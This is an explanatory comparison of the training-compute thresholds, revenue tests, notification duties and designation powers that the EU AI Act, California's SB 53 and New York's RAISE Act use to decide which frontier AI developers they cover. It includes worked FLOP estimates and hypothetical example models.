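# Which frontier AI developers are covered: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act compared

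## Training compute and the three laws

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place special duties on the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models. Lawmakers wanted to regulate the few models that might cause large-scale damage without covering every university group and start-up that trains a neural network. They had no agreed test of how dangerous a model is, so they used the amount of computation that went into training it as a proxy. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add models below it. The two states set theirs at 10^26 and reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

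### What a FLOP count measures

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Computers do this by repeatedly multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" refers to the way the machine stores numbers with a decimal part). Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training. The similar abbreviation FLOPS, where the S stands for "per second", normally refers to the speed of a chip, and some commentary on these laws confuses the two.

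The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the AI Act, give developers two ways to estimate total training compute. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For one model, the Commission assumes chips that peak at 989 trillion operations per second and run at half of that. At this rate, ten thousand chips would need a little over 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 234 days to reach 10^26.

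The other way starts from the model itself, and for a dense language model it comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameter to improve the prediction takes about four more.

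"Dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models are not dense. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so using its total parameter count in the formula would overstate the compute. The formula also omits the computation that relates the tokens in an input to one another, which is negligible when the model is large compared with the length of its input.

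One of the Commission's own examples is a small model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Keep the 18 trillion tokens, imagine a model with 100 billion parameters instead, and the total lands just above the EU line:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Other models in the same guidelines trained on 36 trillion tokens. With that much data and a hypothetical 500 billion parameters, the total lands just above the American line:

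6 × (500 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU threshold of 10^25. The larger example has five times the parameters of the smaller one and uses twice the data. On the same hardware, it would take ten times the chip time and presumably cost about ten times as much. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP has used five times the EU threshold but only half the American one.

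Training compute appeals to regulators mostly for practical reasons. It combines model size and quantity of data into one number, which developers can estimate before training ends. The European Commission admits that it is an "imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only play chess, and so is not a general-purpose model despite the compute used. Compute can also understate a model's ability, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. There is also some room for disagreement about which operations to count, such as those used to generate artificial training data.

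### The three laws in outline

The AI Act is a regulation of June 2024 that covers many uses of AI. Its fifth chapter sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The lower tier applies to every provider of such a model. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the Union market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on, though providers of some openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duty. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

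The EU AI Act's upper tier, which covers models with systemic risk, is the one to compare with the American laws. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this tier once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Only the Commission can enforce the chapter, through its AI Office.

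The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers with models already on the market before the first of those dates have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), describes the new powers as significant. The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. How often it will do so is another matter. In a notice on its help site, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical talks with providers as its first tool and the formal powers as something to use where talks are not enough. The Commission's plan to delay other parts of the Act, those on high-risk AI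 systems, does not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly a disclosure law and has applied since 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own precautions and public bodies checking their claims. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two groups of developers. A frontier developer is, roughly, anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within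 15 days. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. In addition to the duties of other frontier developers, it must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and summarise the assessments in its transparency reports. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally.

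California's "catastrophic risk" is much narrower than the EU's "systemic risk", which extends to fundamental rights. California's term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

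Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A company above 10^26 training operations but below $500 million in revenue has duties under the Act, but it does not face this penalty, and most of its duties carry no other fine. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will apply from 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that the legislature would enact later. The earlier, considerably tougher version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy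 Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The final amendment, which the law firm Wiley dates to 27 March 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), adopted California's thresholds and most of California's duties, including the framework and the transparency report.

New York's law still differs from California's in several ways. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Large frontier developers must also file an ownership statement and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules under it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, again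 only from large frontier developers. New York left out California's whistleblower protections and exempted academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law as well, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two state laws.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The higher threshold is slightly older. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold is still the reference point for most state bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks. The EU's negotiators also used it as a benchmark for their rules on general-purpose models, but the political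 agreement they reached in December 2023 set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

California's 10^26 threshold came from a failed bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if the computing also cost more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. It would also have covered developers who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further for their own purposes), starting at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Critics objected less to these thresholds than to the bill's other provisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists new liability for harms, a requirement to build in a way to shut models down, and identity checks on cloud computing customers.

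Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous". He then commissioned an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended the "trust but verify" approach. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability provisions, shutdown requirement and customer checks. It kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the model-cost test with one based on the developer's revenue.

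That does not seem to answer the governor's objection, because a small but dangerous model falls outside SB 53, just as it would have fallen outside SB 1047. In the findings in AGORA's copy of the Act, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The EU partly addresses this problem by giving the Commission the power to designate individual models.

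Both numbers date from the last months of 2023. They look like attempts to set apart the top of the range of training compute at the time, and nothing suggests that anyone had measured a point at which models become dangerous.

### The coverage tests side by side

Company size matters only in the American laws. A start-up with hardly any revenue is subject to the EU's upper-tier duties if it places a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the Union market. Either state law would apply to the same start-up only if it trained a model with five times as much compute, and it would then have only the lighter duties. New York also limits its law to models with some connection to the state, a restriction SB 53 does not contain.

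| Test | EU AI Act (upper tier) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size test | None | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included, for the heavier duties | Same as California |
| Designation power | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | None | None |
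| Territorial test | The provider places the model on the Union market | None in the text | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

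## The EU presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to general-purpose AI models, so a provider has to determine whether its model is general-purpose before it asks whether the systemic-risk tier applies.

### Whether the model is general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can become part of many different downstream products. Such models typically learn from large amounts of data without human labelling, though the definition does not strictly require this. The definition applies regardless of how the provider releases the model. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

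The 10^25 FLOP test applies to the model, which the Act distinguishes from the products built on it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system". Article 3(66) defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes.

None of this specifies how general a model must be to qualify. The European Commission concluded in its July 2025 guidelines that it could not draw up a precise list of qualifying tasks or capabilities. Its indicative criterion, which developers can check for themselves, is 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language (including speech and computer code), images or video.

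The figure of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The one billion comes from recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. In support, the Commission gives estimates for eight unnamed models of about that size, which range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Parameter count and compute match only loosely in these examples. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute and falls below 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters exceeds 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion.

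The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The final version raised it tenfold and added the condition about outputs, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its original reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it decided were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that might be.

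The condition about outputs covers models that generate text or speech because they can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because they can produce varied material.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both conditions, since it produces text, but the Commission would not consider it general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. The same goes for a model that only reads text aloud or only composes songs. Conversely, an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose. The criterion is fairly weak legally because it appears only in guidelines,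 which do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who disagrees with them will probably have to defend that view.

### High-impact capabilities

The Act's underlying test for the upper tier is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" (Article 51(1)(a)), which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to those capabilities. Such a risk has a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. A model can also enter the tier by designation, under separate criteria.

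Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" to evaluate capabilities. The Commission was supposed to specify these in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but had not done so when it published the guidelines. That leaves training compute as the main criterion, through the presumption in Article 51(2) that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. In early 2025 the Commission described this threshold as a way to capture models at or beyond the state of the art. It said a handful of companies made such models and that training one cost tens of millions of euros.

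However, the most advanced models keep improving, while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. The Commission says in its guidelines that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, and that it expects that level to rise. Each year, then, training a model with 10^25 FLOP is weaker evidence that it matches the best models available. A new model just above the threshold in late 2026 is probably some way behind the leading models.

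On its wording, Article 51(1)(a) covers any general-purpose model with frontier capabilities, even one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If an efficient developer trained such a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would not apply to it. The Commission also considers that, for now, only a compute threshold triggers the duty to notify, either 10^25 FLOP or a separate threshold for modified models. The provider of the efficient model would seem to have upper-tier duties in theory, but in practice little would happen unless the Commission designated the model.

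### What goes into the total

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, but a developer could draw the boundaries of training in several places. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it says providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This rule generalises Recital 111, which counts work done before deployment to make the model more capable, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. The Commission also says whether to count the compute in some common cases.

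| What the compute was for | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, discarded data included |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
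| Evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and other diagnostics | No |
| Experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the threshold, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. The exemption for public synthetic data looks like a practical concession, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

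The list also partly covers reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The general rule seems to include the compute used to generate the attempts, but compute used to train a separate reward model to score them does not count.

Distillation is probably the most important exclusion. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger parent, and the student can end up much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Suppose a company owns a parent model with 500 billion parameters that took 10^26 FLOP to train. It has the parent write 2 trillion tokens of private training text and keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text costs:

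2 × (500 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The company then trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the text it kept:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. This total excludes the 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent. The Commission does not explain the exclusion. It may have reasoned that a parent on the EU market would have upper-tier duties of its own, but those duties do not make the student any less capable.

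Compute used after a model's release can also count toward the threshold. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as development of the same model, and expects the provider to monitor compute throughout that development. This seems to go further than the recital, which refers to compute "prior to deployment". On the Commission's reading, a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could enter the upper tier a year later because its provider kept training it. Different rules apply when another company does the extra training.

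### Two ways to estimate it

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent. They must document their assumptions. Every operation counts equally regardless of its numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by training at lower precision.

The hardware-based method works from the chips, their running time and their speed. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100 chips, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 50 percent utilisation, this gives:

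370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is well above the threshold for general-purpose models and well below the threshold for systemic risk. When the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. For example, a hypothetical company might pre-train a model on 8,000 of the same chips for 35 days at 40 percent utilisation, then use 3,000 chips for 20 days at 25 percent utilisation for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills and behaviour.

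Pre-training: 8,000 × (35 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Post-training: 3,000 × (20 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.25 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training alone would have left the model just below the line, and post-training takes it over.

The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model. The developer multiplies the number of passes through the network during training by the number of operations in each pass. For a large dense language model this reduces to 6 × P × D, the formula for parameters and training tokens. The token count includes repeats. One of the Commission's examples has 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of only 61 billion tokens, but its developer ran through the dataset 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion tokens in all:

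6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Counting each token only once would give a figure just under 10^21, and the model would appear to fall far short of even the 10^23 criterion.

Records of chip use cover every stage of training, but they can include work that the Commission does not ask providers to count, such as calculations repeated to save memory. The formula excludes this work, but it covers only the training passes, so developers must separately add any compute they used to generate private synthetic data.

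The 30 percent margin matters mostly near the threshold. A provider could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission bases the duty to notify on the estimate, so this provider would not have to notify yet, but it would have to keep monitoring.

The presumption relies on providers to count their own training compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,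 the requests show that the Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

The accounting rules do not seem to have changed since July 2025. The Commission can review the guidelines whenever experience or technology makes it necessary, but in late August 2026 its download page still listed the original files and no revised version. The AI Office has since added an FAQ that covers the compute thresholds, among other topics, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

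The underlying provisions are also unchanged. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52. The amendments to Article 3 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) concern safety components and company sizes, and do not change the definitions of general-purpose models and systemic risk.

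### Notifying the Commission

Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition will probably be the usual trigger, because developers plan large training runs and allocate the compute in advance, so they normally know before they start whether a model will cross the threshold.

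The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks from then to notify the Commission. A company that decides in January on a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, due to finish in June, should notify in January or early February, before there is a model to test. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to monitor its actual and expected compute, and notify if the forecast rises above the threshold. The hypothetical company with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would have to notify before it started if it had planned the post-training from the beginning. If it decided on the post-training later, the two weeks would run from when it knew the extra work would take the model over the threshold.

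In its notification, the provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. It files the notification through EU SEND, the platform named in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and companies already training or planning such a model for later release had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can fine it and place the model in the upper tier anyway.

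### Contesting the presumption

Article 52(2) allows a provider to include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks and so does not belong in the upper tier.

The most obvious argument against the presumption is that the model is not capable enough. Systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model that does not match the most advanced ones cannot present it. A provider might also concede the capabilities and argue that the model is safe anyway, most naturally because of its safeguards. But the Commission does not accept safeguards, whether in place or planned, as grounds for leaving the upper tier. In its view, the model still poses the risks, and safeguards are part of the risk reduction that the tier requires. It is hard to see what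 other safety argument would succeed, and the Commission gives no example of one.

The provider bears the burden of proof. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, for example from scaling analyses that extrapolate from smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to send any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, parameter count, training data selection, expected tools and maximum input length. The arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, which sounds like a high standard.

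When the Commission weighs a provider's arguments against the presumption, it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider should therefore have a better chance of success with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than with one at 8 × 10^25. This is somewhat circular, because the provider is arguing that compute is a poor guide to its model's risk. Timing is also a problem, because providers submit their arguments with the notification, and one that notifies before pre-training can offer only forecasts.

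The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition for the upper tier and continue while the Commission considers these arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the Commission's file and allow it to respond. A rejection confirms that the model has been in the upper tier since it met the condition.

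If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the upper-tier duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the separate criteria.

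### A presumption compared with a definition

Under a rebuttable presumption, proof of one fact counts as proof of another until someone shows otherwise. The EU rule treats compute, which is easy to prove, as proof of capability, which is what matters under the law. California's 10^26 threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model, so evidence that a model performs poorly has no bearing on whether it is one.

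Because the EU threshold is a presumption of systemic risk rather than a definition, a developer whose model exceeds it can ask the Commission to take the model out of the upper tier. For example, a developer might spend 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run that goes badly, perhaps because of poor data, and end up with a model no better than others a tenth of its size. It could then send the Commission the model's disappointing benchmark scores to support its request.

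For most models above the threshold, the difference will probably be small, because the Act treats a successful challenge as exceptional and the provider has to comply in the meantime. The Act also gives providers no express way to challenge the presumption later, when newer models have overtaken one that was among the best at notification. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and Article 52 mentions arguments only as something a provider submits "with its notification". Providers can request reassessment later, but only for models that the Commission has designated under its separate criteria. A company that trained an equally capable model today, with the same compute, could argue that the model was nowhere near the frontier and might well win.

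## The Commission's power to designate models below the line

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may still be as capable as the leading models, or have so many users that a fault in it would cause damage across the EU. Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission put such a model in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission must find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced models, taking into account seven criteria in Annex XIII. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of independent scientific experts.

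### Two routes to designation

The Commission's main power to designate models below the compute threshold is in Article 52(4) of the AI Act, which lets it designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria. Article 52(1) also lets it designate a model when it "becomes aware" of systemic risks that it was not notified of. That wording could cover an efficient model below the threshold. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats Article 52(1) as a response to providers that broke a duty to notify. It also considers that only compute triggers that duty, so it will normally have to use Article 52(4) for a model below the threshold.

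The route affects when the upper-tier duties start. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission designates a model under Article 52(4), they apply from when it informs the provider of its decision. A provider whose model was designated after a year on the market would not have had these duties during that year.

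### The Annex XIII criteria

The first three criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter) concern what went into the model. The other four (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's site, artificialintelligenceact.eu) concern what the model can do and how many people use it.

- (a) The number of parameters. This is easy to establish but a weak guide to capability, because newer small models often outperform older large ones.
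- (b) The quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens. A FLOP count reflects how much data a model trained on but not how good the data was, so this criterion can pick up something that the 10^25 threshold misses.
- (c) The amount of training compute, either in FLOP or as indicated by a combination of other variables, such as estimated cost, training time and energy use. The alternatives would help if the provider's own figure were missing or doubtful. There is no minimum.
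- (d) The types of input and output, the state of the art for each type, and special kinds of data such as biological sequences. The Commission could compare an image generator with other image generators, for instance. A tool that only designs proteins would stay out of reach however dangerous it was, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.
- (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. These include how many tasks it can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to.
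- (f) Whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Act presumes that it does once at least 10,000 businesses based in the EU have access to the model as registered users.
- (g) How many end-users have registered. The annex attaches no figure to this.

The Act does not rank or weight the seven criteria. *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment", so a model can qualify without scoring highly on all of them. In an answer about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the European Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

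A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but this is only one of seven criteria and does not establish systemic risk. Reaching that number does not automatically move a provider into the upper tier, and on the Commission's reading the provider does not have to tell anyone. The count works better for companies that sell access through accounts than for companies whose models anyone can download, which may have hardly any registered users to count. The Commission can update the criteria by delegated act.

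### Alerts from the scientific panel

The panel has up to 60 members, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one, and requires at least four-fifths of them to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Article 51 conditions for the upper tier. Oddly, Article 52(4) refers only to alerts on the first ground. If the panel suspected that a small model had reached frontier capabilities but could not yet identify a concrete risk, its alert would rest on the second. This omission probably makes little practical difference, since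 the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, regardless of how the model came to its attention.

At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, which means 31 on a panel of 60. The alert must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to close it or to begin using its powers, after informing the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. Those powers include requesting documents and evaluating the model, and the process can lead to designation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). But designation is a separate decision with no deadline, and an alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model.

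The panel may find it hard to gather evidence. It can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but a third of its members must support this, and the AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If a provider never notified the Commission of a model, the panel would probably have to start with public benchmark results and any tests it could run itself.

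### Two models at half the threshold

Suppose two companies each place on the Union market a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. One, the efficient model, is the 50-billion-parameter student from the earlier distillation example, and it matches the leading models in capability. The other, the popular model, is well behind them but has a very large user base.

| Annex XIII criterion | Efficient model | Popular model |
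|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 50 billion | 70 billion |
| (b) Data | 10 trillion tokens, including 200 billion chosen from a stronger model's output | 12 trillion tokens, mostly web text |
| (c) Training compute | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) Input and output | Text and code | Text and images in, text out |
| (e) Capabilities | Frontier benchmark scores, good at long tasks with tools | Well below the frontier |
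| (f) Registered business users in the EU | 800 | 25,000 |
| (g) Registered end-users | 50,000 | 60 million |

The case for designating the efficient model is strong. Its parameter count and compute are modest, but the European Commission describes designation as a way to cover models that may pose systemic risks below the compute threshold. The small user base should not matter much either, because either equivalent capabilities or equivalent impact is enough. The provider's best argument would probably be that benchmarks overstate its model's capabilities, for example because the model learned to do well on tests without becoming as reliable as its parent model in ordinary use. The Commission could check this by evaluating the model.

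The harder problem is finding out about the efficient model. On the Commission's reading, its provider has no duty to notify. The AI Office will presumably notice the model within days if the company advertises its benchmark scores, but might take much longer if the company releases it quietly or sells it only to a few business customers.

The Act does not clearly say whether the Commission can designate a popular model for its reach alone. The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) suggest that it can. The Commission took a similar view in its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, which state that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through longer tasks.

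The main argument against designating a model for its user numbers alone is that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model well behind the frontier does not have those capabilities, however many people use it. The chairs who drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, relied on this definition. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. If user numbers were enough, the total could be much higher.

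A provider above 10^25 FLOP can ask to leave the upper tier by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It would also be inconsistent to place a weaker model with less compute in that tier because it is popular. However, the Commission can still designate a model after accepting such arguments, so impact could count separately.

The Commission could probably designate the popular model, but a decision based only on user numbers would be open to challenge. The decision would be easier to defend if the Commission could identify a capability that becomes dangerous at that scale. For example, a model that is moderately good at manipulating people might be a minor concern with 50,000 users and a serious one with 60 million.

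Either designation would still apply after the provider updated the model, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model. A successor with its own pre-training run would need a new decision.

### Reassessment

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Article 52(4), but not until six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the designation. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

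Because a request for reassessment must give new reasons, a company that thinks the Commission misjudged its model from the start would presumably have to go to the EU courts instead. Reassessment is more useful when circumstances change. For example, the efficient model's provider might argue after a year that its model no longer matched the best ones, or the popular model's provider might show that most of its customers had left.

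### The public list and the record so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The list covers models above the compute threshold as well as designated ones. The Act sets no date for the first list.

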